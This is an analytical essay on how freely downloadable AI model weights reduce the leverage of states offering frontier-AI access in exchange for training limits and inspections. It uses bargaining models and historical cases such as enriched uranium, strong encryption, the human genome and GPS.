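# Open-weight AI models and the value of access bargains between states

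## What is an access bargain, and what is an open-weight model?

An access bargain is an exchange between states in which one accepts limits on its AI development, or inspections of it, and receives some of the benefits of advanced AI in return. An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer has published for anyone to download and run. Open-weight models can weaken access bargains because a supplier who offers access as a reward must be able to withhold it, and nobody can withhold a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. How much this weakens a bargain depends on what the supplier is offering and how much of it the downloaded model can replace.

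In an access bargain, a country with a handful of data centres and a small AI industry might agree not to train any model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure computing work), and to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to check. In return, a state whose companies build frontier models, the most capable in existence, promises the country's ministries, hospitals and universities cheap use of those models for as long as the inspectors find nothing wrong. This promise is called the benefit guarantee. If the country starts a forbidden training run, it loses that access.

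The country in this example is invented, but the terms come from published proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose both the ceiling and the inspectors in a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would encourage other states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions in reserve for states that refuse. Scher and colleagues treat access as an extra incentive because they expect most governments to sign once they understand the risks. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) also treat avoiding harm as the main reason to sign, and shared technology as an extra incentive for states that are not at the forefront.

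*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a "Grand Bargain" in which access plays a larger part. It takes up a proposal for an AI counterpart to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for spreading civil nuclear technology. Members would commit to developing AI safely and to keeping high-risk frontier models away from non-members. The second commitment matters more here because membership is worth less if outsiders can get the models anyway.

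No treaty of this kind is in force. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses limits on frontier development as proposals, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own draft does not yet exist. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a binding AI convention, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no ceiling on training. The convention has yet to take effect, which requires five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only party to have done so in September, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio.

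### What a supplier can share

Dennis and colleagues define international AI benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits across borders. They divide what a supplier could share into development resources, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. For a bargain, it also matters whether the supplier can withdraw a benefit after sharing it, and this varies within each category as well as between them.

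Development resources are what a country needs to build or adapt AI for itself: computing power (compute), technical talent, data, and knowledge of training methods. A supplier that provides compute through the cloud can increase, reduce, or withdraw it. Chips that it has shipped are much harder to get back, and engineers keep their training even if a treaty collapses. These resources also depend on one another. Chips are of little use to a country without people who can use them, so a serious offer may have to include several resources at once.

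Access to systems means using models that somebody else has built. A user can reach a model through a finished application such as a chatbot, through a programming interface, or by holding a copy of the model. Suppliers can widen access with subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries or export credit. The sums have been small so far. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI technology.

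Financial proceeds are money from AI profits or from taxes on them. One scheme, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies commit in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. An advantage of money is that the recipient can spend it on anything. A supplier can cancel future payments but will struggle to recover money it has already paid. Open-weight models threaten the value of financial proceeds less than the value of access to systems, because a free model is not a direct substitute for cash.

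### Aid and inducement

The same subsidised service can be a gift or a payment, depending on whether the supplier would withdraw it if the recipient refused the supplier's conditions. A donor whose aim is growth in poor countries has no reason to withdraw the service if the recipient will not sign a treaty on training runs, but a supplier who is buying restraint has to, because otherwise the recipient could refuse the restraint and keep the service.

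Dennis and colleagues draw this distinction by motive. They call two motives altruistic: spreading economic gains, and helping low- and middle-income countries to develop and govern technology on their own terms. Under the third, benefit sharing is "a diplomatic lever", and a government might tie access to participation in a safety agreement. Actual programmes mix altruistic and diplomatic motives. The United States has pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, and China lists shared benefits among the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. Neither government had to demand a signed agreement in return to win goodwill. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, compare benefit sharing in general to foreign aid, as a contest for soft power, and doubt that it will make poorer countries more independent.

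Some definitions deliberately make conditions part of benefit sharing. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) describe benefit sharing as fair distribution "under conditions of safety" and count stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities as one of its pillars.

Aid and inducement are still worth distinguishing because the same arrangement can defeat the purpose of one while serving the other. If a health ministry comes to rely on a foreign model, a donor who wanted the country to become self-sufficient has failed, but a supplier who wants a treaty to hold can now make a stronger threat to withdraw access. Dennis and colleagues call the darker version of this "coercion". They include cases where a leading state restricts trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offers to relax the restriction in return for concessions.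 The recipient also worries that the supplier will break its word after the country has given up building anything itself.

### How a model is made and used

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher and colleagues. The weights determine almost everything the model can do, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

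Training is the process that sets the weights. For a language model, the developer starts with random weights, gives the model a stretch of text, and has it predict what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction a little better. According to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite, the largest known training datasets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Repeating these steps across so much text uses the compute that treaty drafters want to cap. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests, during which the weights stay fixed. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training does, but the total for a whole civil service is substantial.

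A developer can build on an existing model through fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually far less than the original training used. A justice ministry could fine-tune a general model on its own country's court rulings, for example, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Distillation is the training of one model on another model's outputs. A developer puts many thousands of questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. The weaker model gains part of the stronger one's ability without anyone handing over the stronger model's weights.

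An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive the answers, while the weights stay on those servers. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar distinction in safety auditing. An auditor with black-box access can only question the model as an ordinary user would, while white-box access can include the weights and the ability to fine-tune them.

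### What the user holds and what the supplier can take back

People use "open source" loosely for any model they can download, including those whose developers publish only the weights. Here, full open source means also publishing the training code and data, so that someone else could in principle rebuild the model. Dennis and colleagues note that developers rarely share everything needed for a full replication.

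| | What the user holds | What the user can do | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | An account; the model stays with the provider | Send requests; fine-tune only if the provider offers it | All future use, for one customer or a whole country |
| Open weights | A copy of the weights, usually under a licence | Run, study and fine-tune the model on its own hardware | Nothing already downloaded; only later versions and support |
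| Full open source | The weights, training code and data | All of the above, and retrain the model given enough compute | Nothing already downloaded, including the method |

Providers already use their control over APIs to withhold access from some countries. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 OpenAI offered neither ChatGPT nor its API in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. They describe Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published, as widely available worldwide, though the platforms that host it have their own rules about which countries they serve. A platform can refuse to serve a country, but it can't stop someone elsewhere from passing on the file.

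A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. It can delete the original page, but every copy works as well as the first and runs without any contact with the developer. A licence may forbid certain uses, and a court may enforce it against a company with assets in the right country, but this is little help against a foreign government running the model in its own data centre. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Dennis and colleagues raise this as a safety problem, noting that under some modes of access it becomes "practically impossible" to restrict a system or recall it if something goes wrong. In a bargain it is also an enforcement problem, because a supplier that provides access by publishing weights cannot withdraw it if the other side later breaks the agreement.

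Even API access cannot be fully revoked. A customer who has spent a year collecting a model's answers can train another model on them, which is called distillation, and keep that model after the provider closes the account. But distillation transfers only part of the original model's capability, and the provider can monitor for it, limit the number of requests and cut off access at any time.

Full open source matters less to most states than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. Most governments lack the compute to train a frontier model, so the training code and data are of limited use to them. The weights alone let these governments skip training, the most expensive step, so it is the weights that compete with a supplier's offer.

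### The objection that sharing is redundant

The first challenge Dennis and colleagues list is that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI widely and quickly without it. They point out that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded openly available language models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, that API prices were falling, and that chips were delivering more computation per dollar. Most people will never need to build a model from scratch to benefit from one. In early 2025, they judged that most of the world could already use free models near the frontier, usually months behind the best closed models.

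The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Download counts don't show whether anyone, such as a hospital, is using a model, and one engineer can download the same model fifty times. The paper also gives reasons for caution. Moderate monthly use of a leading model through its API (a million tokens in and a million out) cost about $18 at the prices the paper cites, or roughly 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection, and even a free model needs hardware and electricity to run.

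The objection is aimed at benefit sharing in general, but its consequences differ for aid and for inducement. If an aid programme turns out to be redundant, the donor can gladly close it, because the people it meant to help have what they need. A supplier that wanted limits and inspections in return for access has lost part of what it had to offer and still has no agreement. Restricting exports can't restore that inducement, at least for the models already in circulation. An access bargain therefore depends on how much of the promised benefit a state can get without signing, and whether the rest is worth accepting inspectors and a ceiling on what it may train.

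## How does a free model change what an offer of access can buy?

A free model raises what a state has if it refuses a deal, so an offer of frontier access can buy only as much restraint as the difference between the two models is worth. Economists call what a party has without the deal its outside option. A state gains by joining an access bargain if:

value of the benefits − cost of the commitments > outside option

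The cost covers whatever the state gives up or puts up with by signing, such as the models it may no longer train, the inspectors in its data centres, and the risk that the supplier will later exploit its reliance. The outside option is the best alternative open to the state, which might run a domestic programme, buy from a rival supplier or pay for an ordinary subscription. If the best alternative is a model that anyone can download, the condition becomes:

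value of frontier access − value of the free model > cost of the commitments

This assumes that the two models do the same jobs, so a state with frontier access gains nothing from also keeping the free one. It also assumes that the supplier would withhold access from a state that refused the bargain. If a government can already buy the frontier model commercially, an offer of access is worth at most the money it saves, whether or not free models exist.

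### A worked example

In an illustrative case, frontier access is worth 100 a year to a state, and the commitments required in return reduce that benefit by 30. With no alternative, the state gains 70 by signing and nothing by refusing, so it signs. Then a company publishes a free model worth 80 to the state. Signing still yields 70, but refusing now yields 80, so the state refuses. The supplier can win it back only by adding something worth more than 10, or by easing the commitments until they reduce the benefit by less than 20.

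If the state loses most of its computing hardware, it can still download the free model but can run it for only a few users, so the model is worth 25 to it. If the deal provides access through an API, the supplier runs the frontier model on its own machines and the state still gets 100. The state signs, because signing yields 70 and refusing yields 25.

The deal has to include that capacity to run the model. If the supplier handed over only a copy of the frontier weights, the state could use them no more widely than it could use the free ones. Scaled down in the same proportion, the frontier weights would be worth about 31. Subtracting the commitments would leave 1, and the state would refuse.

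| | No free model | Free model, enough compute | Free model, little compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | 0 | 80 | 25 |
| Value of signing, if the commitments cost 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Does the state sign? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest cost the state would bear for access (with running capacity) | Just under 100 | Just under 20 | Just under 75 |

The bottom row measures the supplier's leverage. The free model cuts leverage over a state that can run the model by four-fifths, and over a state that mostly can't by a quarter. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the same relationship qualitatively, saying that American leverage could grow if frontier models pulled further ahead, while frontier competition could have lower stakes for many countries if open-source and fast-follower models stayed competitive.

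Offers of older models lose the most value when free models are available. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use benefits to win agreements, suggests offering models one to three generations behind the American frontier, since these might still be better than anything consumers could otherwise get. That works only while nobody publishes comparable weights, because a state gains nothing from being offered a model if it can already download an equally valuable one.

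### How the two sides divide the gain

The participation condition gives the least that a state will accept. How much more it gets depends on bargaining. The Nash bargaining solution, a common way to predict the outcome, picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If the sides can pay each other, and money is worth the same to both, each gets the value of its outside option plus half of the joint gain.

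Suppose the supplier values the state's commitments at 60, can serve the state at no cost, and gets nothing without a deal. The deal creates 130 in total, which is the 100 the state gains from access, minus the 30 it loses by making the commitments, plus the supplier's 60. With no free model, the whole 130 is a gain, and the two sides split it evenly at 65 each. Before any payment, signing is worth 70 to the state and 60 to the supplier, so the state pays the supplier 5 or accepts slightly stricter inspections.

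With a free model worth 80, the state already has 80 of the 130, so the joint gain shrinks to 50. Split equally, that gain leaves the state with 80 + 25 = 105 and the supplier with 25. To bring the state from 70 to 105, the supplier must pay it 35. Each point that the free model adds to the state's outside option moves half a point from the supplier to the state. If the state has little compute and the free model is worth only 25 to it, the supplier pays 7.5.

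In this example, the state loses 30 by making the commitments and gains only 20 from frontier access beyond what the free model provides, so the supplier must offer at least 10 more. The deal survives because the supplier values the commitments highly, but it would collapse if the supplier valued them at less than 10. A free model therefore ends bargains over restraint that the supplier wants only mildly, and requires the supplier to offer more for restraint it wants strongly.

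For free models, the Nash division, which starts from the outside option, seems the better guide, because a state can use a downloaded model while its negotiators are still talking and so has less reason to hurry. An alternative that a state can take up only by ending the talks, such as an exclusive contract with a rival supplier, is better treated as a minimum on what the state gets. In that case, a threat to leave may matter only if leaving beats what the state could get by staying. If a free model worked this way, one worth 80 would raise what the state gets from 65 to 80 and no further, and one worth 25 would change nothing.

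*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies bargaining theory to firms. A developer and a specialist company that fine-tunes its model negotiate the developer's share of the revenue, δ. The developer also chooses how open to make the model, from ω = 0 (unreleased) to ω = 1 (fully open), and receives a fraction εω + δ(1 − ω) of the revenue, where ε represents gains in reputation. At full openness this fraction is just ε, so the developer can use openness to "remove or weaken the bargain". The specialist has to pay to run an open model itself, and Qiu and colleagues find that it walks away if this would cost more than its share of the revenue, much like the state with little compute.

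The developer of an open-weight model gives up its own bargaining position in exchange for reputation and lower running costs. A state that offers access may lose its bargaining position without choosing to, because a company in another country can publish weights that undercut the offer.

### Withdrawal becomes a weaker penalty

A supplier needs the state to keep the commitments it signs, and the usual penalty for cheating is to withdraw access. Suppose the supplier wins the state over by adding 15 a year, so that the state gets 85 inside the deal and 80 outside it. If the state cheats for a year before inspectors catch it, it keeps the 30 it would have given up by complying. Once expelled, it loses 5 a year, so its losses take six years to cancel the gain. Without the free model, the state would lose 85 a year after expulsion from the same deal, which would cancel the gain in about four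 months.

So a payment large enough to get a signature may be too small to deter cheating. The supplier could offer more, but the other state may doubt that the payments will continue. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can work even when the leader cannot credibly promise to keep paying, because the laggard can still threaten to resume racing if the leader stops sharing.

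Other penalties reduce the outside option directly. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal under which states would earn certification partly by restricting trade in AI products with uncertified states. Under this restriction, a state that cheated could lose paid services and export markets, but it would keep any weights it had already downloaded.

When two powers can each build frontier systems, the main penalty for breaking an agreement may be the race that follows. In *Part III* of a report on AI chips with built-in means of enforcing agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model two powers that have each promised restraint. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an unrestricted race is worth U. Secret cheating is worthwhile only if U × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (cheat's chance of winning) is greater than 1. With U at 1.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, a cheat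 would need at least a 74% chance of winning. Access to the other side's models is not part of this calculation, so free weights leave the deterrent largely in place. The calculation may overstate the deterrent, because Aarne and Petrie count losing the race as no better than catastrophe but concede that real states would probably prefer losing.

Free weights can still affect such rivals by narrowing the gap between them. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A leader who is far ahead has little reason to share, and a laggard who is close behind may prefer to try to overtake. Free weights could bring a distant laggard close enough for the leader to offer a deal, or bring a nearby one so close that it refuses the deal.

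### When a free fallback makes joining easier

One drawback of signing is the risk, described by Dennis and colleagues, that the supplier will break its promise or exploit the state's reliance. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists the power to revoke API access as an advantage for the supplier, but the same power gives the recipient a reason to hesitate. The essay's remedy is to proceed in reversible steps. For instance, China might halt a frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. A free model gives any state that can run it a weaker form of this protection.

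The insurance lowers the cost of signing, which the worked example fixed at 30. Suppose 15 of that 30 is the expected cost of coercion, because there is a 15% chance that the supplier will threaten to cut the state off and extract concessions worth the full 100. If the state can fall back on a free model worth 80, it will concede at most 20 to keep its access. The expected cost of coercion then falls from 15 to 3, and the total cost from 30 to 18. Signing is now worth 82 and refusing is worth 80, so the state signs without any added payment.

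Still, the state gains 2 by signing, whereas it would have gained 70 without the free model. For a state with no AI programme of its own, the free model adds its full value to the outside option but only part of it to the deal. The fallback reduces the damage to the bargain, but it does not make the state more willing to sign than it was before the free model existed.

A free model can instead make a state more willing to sign if the agreement would close a good domestic programme. Suppose the same state has such a programme, worth 75. Without a free model, signing yields 70 and refusing yields 75, so the state refuses. With one, signing yields 82 and refusing yields 80, so it joins, because closing its programme no longer leaves it wholly dependent on the supplier. The margins are small and depend on the chosen numbers, but open weights could make joining easier in this way for countries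 that have capable national programmes and strongly fear dependence.

That fear appears in current policy debates. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), middle powers cannot match the United States or China across all of AI and need enough choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination. ORF Middle East, a policy institute, likewise wants them to build their AI governance around exit options. A second supplier can serve the same purpose as a free model. Ethiopia, according to an article in Lawfare, split a follow-on telecoms contract between two Chinese vendors to recover leverage it had lost to the first.

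### Leverage moves to the scarce complement

A free model is worth little to a state that lacks the compute to run it. Economists call goods that people use together complements, and when one becomes free, buyers will pay more for the others. In the worked example, the state with little compute gets 25 from the free model and would get 80 if it could run it widely. Extra computing capacity alone is therefore worth 55 to it, well above the 30 it would give up by making commitments in return. Before the model's release, the same capacity would have been worth nothing to a state with no model to run. A supplier whose models become less valuable to a state may therefore gain leverage over that state through its chips, although whether compute can replace model access as the main object of a bargain also depends on how much compute the state needs and who else sells it.

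Leverage can move from a model to a complement, something used alongside it, only if the complement is scarce and someone can withhold it. Chips and the machines that make them may meet both conditions. An article in Just Security argues that open-weight releases have spread innovation so widely that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, but that the controls still preserve leverage over critical points in the supply chain.

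Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* also expects much of the value to go to hardware and physical providers and to the businesses that put models to use. For those businesses, the bottleneck is organisational. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, similarly expects most of AI's economic and strategic value to come from deployment and other work downstream of the model. If they are right, some of the leverage a supplier loses may not pass to anyone else. A ministry with paper records and untrained staff needs years of reform before it can use a free model. A foreign government can help with that reform, but would have little it could later cut off.

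The states that suppliers want to recruit have some complements of their own. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, advises countries to offer frontier companies specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Reed lists data centres, advanced manufacturing and supply-chain inputs among the things that middle powers could contribute. A country that hosts data centres a supplier badly needs can ask for more than access in return for restraint.

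### What a single value leaves out

The worked example treats income as the state's only concern, but governments also care about who controls the systems they depend on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) credits open weights with spreading the capacity to develop, evaluate and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. If a state values that independence at 15, a free model whose performance is worth 80 has a total value of 95, and frontier access adds only 5.

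Access to a frontier model can remain valuable for security even when a free model is good enough for other work. A model that is a few months old may draft a ministry's letters as well as a new one but fail to stop an attacker with newer tools. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work. It also argues that the restricted distribution of Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities from the American company Anthropic, is turning frontier access into a question of sovereignty. The same free model could be worth 80 for office work and 20 for cyber defence, so an offer confined to cyber defence might retain leverage that a general offer had lost.

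Economic benefits may not be enough to persuade a state to make the largest sacrifices, such as closing its frontier programme, even when no free model is available. The state may also insist on "power-sharing", which *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes from benefit sharing. Power-sharing shifts the balance of power between supplier and recipient, for example by giving the recipient a say in how the most advanced models are used.

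States might also sign because they fear what unrestrained AI development could do. In the original example, a reduction in risk worth more than 10 to the state would make it sign despite the free model. But the reduction counts only if the state's own signature helps bring it about. A small country may expect the large powers to keep the agreement going without it, so it could refuse inspectors and still benefit from the added safety.

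These values will also change over the life of an agreement. Finke notes that incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the capability gap between the leading state and the next. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, warns that governments which assume AI will be available everywhere may have to scramble for access at the last minute, on whatever terms they can get. The 80 in the example should therefore be a forecast of what free models will be worth while the commitments last. If the state expects new free models to fall behind until they are worth 40 and a frontier model is worth 100, the difference of 60 is twice the cost of the commitments, and the state signs.

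## Have suppliers lost leverage before when a technology spread freely?

Suppliers have lost leverage before when a technology spread freely, but with enriched uranium, the case most like an access bargain, they lost it mainly to competing sellers. Under this kind of rival supply, buyers turn to a second seller, who still controls the good and can set conditions. Free diffusion differs because users hold copies they can run and pass on without anyone's permission. Both improve a state's position if it refuses a deal. Rival sellers can recover some of the lost leverage by agreeing on common conditions, but nobody can add conditions to copies already in circulation. Publishing weights counts as free diffusion even when a foreign company does it, though that company may look like a rival seller.

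The leverage a supplier keeps should depend on whether it can take back what it has given and whether users still need something it controls. Enriched uranium, strong encryption, the human genome and GPS differ on both points.

### Enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 2–3%, while weapons need more than 90%. A country with its own enrichment plant is much closer to making weapons, so from the mid-1950s the United States offered other countries the fuel but kept the enrichment process secret. Recipients promised to use American supplies peacefully and accepted American inspections. According to *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Washington expected recipients' dependence on its fuel to play a central part in enforcing these terms.

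Reactors use up their fuel, so buyers depended on further deliveries, which the United States could refuse. At the prices that GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in early 1975, a year's replacement enrichment for a 1,000-megawatt reactor cost about $4.2 million. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, a secret study from late 1974, said that attractive supply had "given us leverage to obtain appropriate safeguards". That leverage even let the United States impose inspections on reactors that other countries had built, if those reactors ran on American fuel.

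For years the United States kept competitors out of uranium enrichment with low prices. When France proposed a joint European enrichment plant in the 1950s, an American offer of cheap and plentiful fuel discouraged France's neighbours from paying for one. France started building its own plant in 1960 anyway. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1970 to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and a French-led company, Eurodif, followed in 1973. The Soviet Union also offered enrichment to Western Europe and Japan, at slightly below American prices and on more flexible terms. SIPRI credits a Soviet contract with France for breaking the American monopoly.

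In 1974 the three American uranium enrichment plants could fuel reactors with a combined output of at most 320,000 megawatts, but signed and pending contracts came to 364,000. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants, stopped signing contracts on 9 June, except for a few that President Nixon had promised to Egypt, Israel and Iran. It resumed in August, but only to clear the backlog. It gave firm contracts to 33 of the 78 pending foreign requests. For the other 45, it offered contracts conditional on regulators approving the reuse of plutonium as fuel. It then ended long-term contracting and left future supply to private companies, none of which had firmly committed to building a large plant.

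Nixon assured the 45 customers that they would get their fuel regardless. The interagency study found that foreign buyers "would clearly prefer the ability to contract" to receiving assurances, and that many were looking for other suppliers or expanding their own programmes. GAO warned that the United States could lose its leverage as a dominant supplier.

The rivals, Urenco and Eurodif, existed before the closure, so it can't explain why they appeared. GAO said only that it may have encouraged them further. In March 1974, three months before the closure, the Commission's Brussels office was already reporting little European interest in long-term American contracts. Yet 33 West European requests arrived by the deadline at the end of June, perhaps because Urenco was running late and the oil crisis had enlarged nuclear programmes. European utilities still wanted American fuel as one source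 among several.

The United States kept some leverage, but much of it came from outside the fuel trade. In the mid-1970s it tried to stop France and West Germany from selling plants that could yield weapons material. South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American military protection, gave up their purchases under pressure, while Pakistan and Brazil resisted. The main supplier states also began meeting in London in 1975 and agreed on common export guidelines the following year. In 1978 Congress required customers without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, and promised reliable fuel to countries that followed non-proliferation policies. SIPRI judges that these unilateral measures were only partly successful. By 1990, according to Nuclear Engineering International, most of the world's utilities could buy from any of four main producers. *The U.S. nuclear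 fuel Gordian knot* (Wald, 2023) describes the United States, which once had a monopoly, as a vulnerable customer that relies on imports.

Reactor fuel is most like API access, because the supplier can stop providing it. The plants that make it are more like chip factories. Planners in 1974 expected a new plant to cost nearly $3 billion and take about eight years to build, so buyers had to wait years for another source of fuel. A company that publishes model weights can give every country an alternative to API access within days.

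Knowledge of how to build centrifuges spread more like a free good. In 1960, the United States reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the technology secret, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still stole designs, which later reached Iran as well. According to *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, nearly all states could now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help. But a state with the knowledge must still build and run the machines, whereas a copied model is ready to use on suitable hardware.

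### Strong encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of the strongest kinds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001), the wider controversy was over how much access the government should have to encrypted data. Officials were trying to keep the technology from foreigners, not trade it to other states for concessions, so this case is evidence more about control over a good than about bargaining.

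Phil Zimmermann's program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) appeared on the internet in 1991, and prosecutors pursued him over its spread abroad. In 1995 he arranged for MIT Press to print the source code (the program as its author writes it) as a book, then applied for a licence to export the book. *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy*, by the consultancy BRG, explains that if officials allowed the export, they would struggle to argue that sending the same text electronically was a crime. If they refused, they would probably lose in court and weaken their other controls. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996.

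PGP's makers used the same loophole on a larger scale the following year. They printed the complete source code of a new version in books, which could lawfully leave the country, and used a typeface designed for scanners (Hoffman, 2020, *The History of Code is Free Speech*). In another case, the government classed a floppy disk as a munition even though it held only code already printed in a book.

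Courts disagreed about whether the export controls were constitutional. A separate Congressional Research Service report (2001) found that the outcome generally depended on whether judges saw the software as expression or as a working device. *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier, 1999) reports that a federal appeals court sided with the challenger in one of these cases, Bernstein, in May 1999. The Commerce Department relaxed the rules in January 2000 and eased them again in October for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

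So the law took nine years to adjust to a program that the government had never controlled. Officials could not recall PGP, and its users needed only an ordinary computer. The government did keep some authority over companies that sold encryption products, which still had reporting duties under the new rules. It could enforce those duties because the companies had businesses to lose.

PGP is the closest of the four cases to open weights, but it needed far less hardware than a large AI model. A sound encryption program can also protect messages for many years, while a model that was impressive at release may soon look weak beside newer ones. It is also unclear whether the legal precedent extends to weights. Some judges protected source code because programmers use it to express ideas to one another, which is harder to argue for billions of numbers that nobody can read.

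### The human genome

Celera Genomics set out in 1998 to sequence human DNA faster than the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort then due to finish in 2005. In his *Prepared Statement* to a congressional subcommittee, Celera's president, Craig Venter, described a plan to sell researchers subscriptions to the company's data. The public project put its own data online daily for free. It also increased its funding and sped up, for fear that Celera might gain commercial control of the genome.

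When the two sides published their drafts in February 2001, many scientists considered Celera's the better one. Academics could download up to a million of its base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) a week for free, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*. At that rate, one researcher would have needed more than 55 years to collect all 2.9 billion. Academics also had to agree not to pass the data to competing databases, according to California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online*. AI companies limit API requests for a similar reason, to hinder distillation.

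Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, found that Celera's intellectual property protection reduced later research and product development on the genes it had sequenced first by about 20 to 30%, compared with genes that had always been public. The protection lasted up to two years, until the public project sequenced the genes again. Evidently, a free version due within two years was not a full substitute for one available immediately. But the lost research does not by itself show that Celera had leverage, because some scientists may have studied other genes instead of paying Celera.

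Celera's business of selling access to genome data lasted about seven years. At its peak, about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions reportedly subscribed. The Scientist's *Dueling Databases* puts its earnings from access in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet Celera was still losing money in April 2005, when it announced that it would close the service and make the data public (Pollack, 2005, *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information*). It kept working on new drugs, for which genetic data was only a starting point.

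Celera also had its own reason to give data away. *Genomics in the public domain* explains that other scientists could not judge the company's claim to have sequenced the genome first without examining the sequence. AI developers that publish weights for the sake of their reputation face a similar choice.

A paid model with a slightly weaker free competitor is in much the same position as Celera's database. However, the human genome was a fixed target, so the public project could finish sequencing it and leave Celera with little extra to sell. AI developers can keep improving their paid models, and the free ones may never catch up. The public project also existed to publish its results, whereas a company that releases weights can decide to stop.

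### GPS

Anyone can use the public GPS signal free, but until 2000 the United States deliberately made it less accurate for national security reasons. This feature, called Selective Availability, let the United States control the quality of a free service for civilian users everywhere. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) announced that the practice would end at midnight on 1 May and that civilian users could expect up to ten times better accuracy.

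Europe was then planning a competing system, Galileo. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) described one theory, that Washington hoped the shutoff would make European officials reconsider Galileo. *Electronic Weapons* (2000), from the military news site StrategyPage, suggested the shutoff was a negotiating move, because the two systems were competing for the same radio frequencies and an international conference on them was about to begin. Both were guesses made at the time. A more ordinary explanation is that a 1996 presidential policy had called for annual reviews of the feature, starting in 2000.

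If the aim was to stop Galileo, it failed, because Europe built the system anyway. A government may want its own navigation system simply because a foreign military controls the existing one, so Galileo's construction doesn't prove that Europe was motivated by degraded signals. The Soviet Union started GLONASS, now Russia's system, for military use and didn't need degraded signals as a reason.

The United States later made its promise harder to break by deciding in 2007 to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the degradation feature. *Selective Availability*, the government's own account, describes the decision as removing a source of uncertainty for civilian users. The United States could still jam the signal in a war zone, but it had given up the ability to degrade it worldwide.

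GPS before 2000 was like a free API, in that users paid nothing but depended continuously on the supplier. An API provider has more precise control because it can cut off a single customer, while Selective Availability degraded the GPS signal for civilians in friendly and hostile countries alike. But an extra GPS user costs the satellite owner nothing, whereas every API request uses computing power. A state that promises free AI access to many countries therefore takes on costs that grow with their use.

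### Recall and continued dependence

| Case | Could the supplier take back what it had given? | Did users still need something it controlled? | What weakened its control | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Not once reactors had burned it | Yes, regular new fuel | Rival sellers | API access; the plants resemble chip factories |
| Encryption | No | No | Free copies and court challenges | Open weights |
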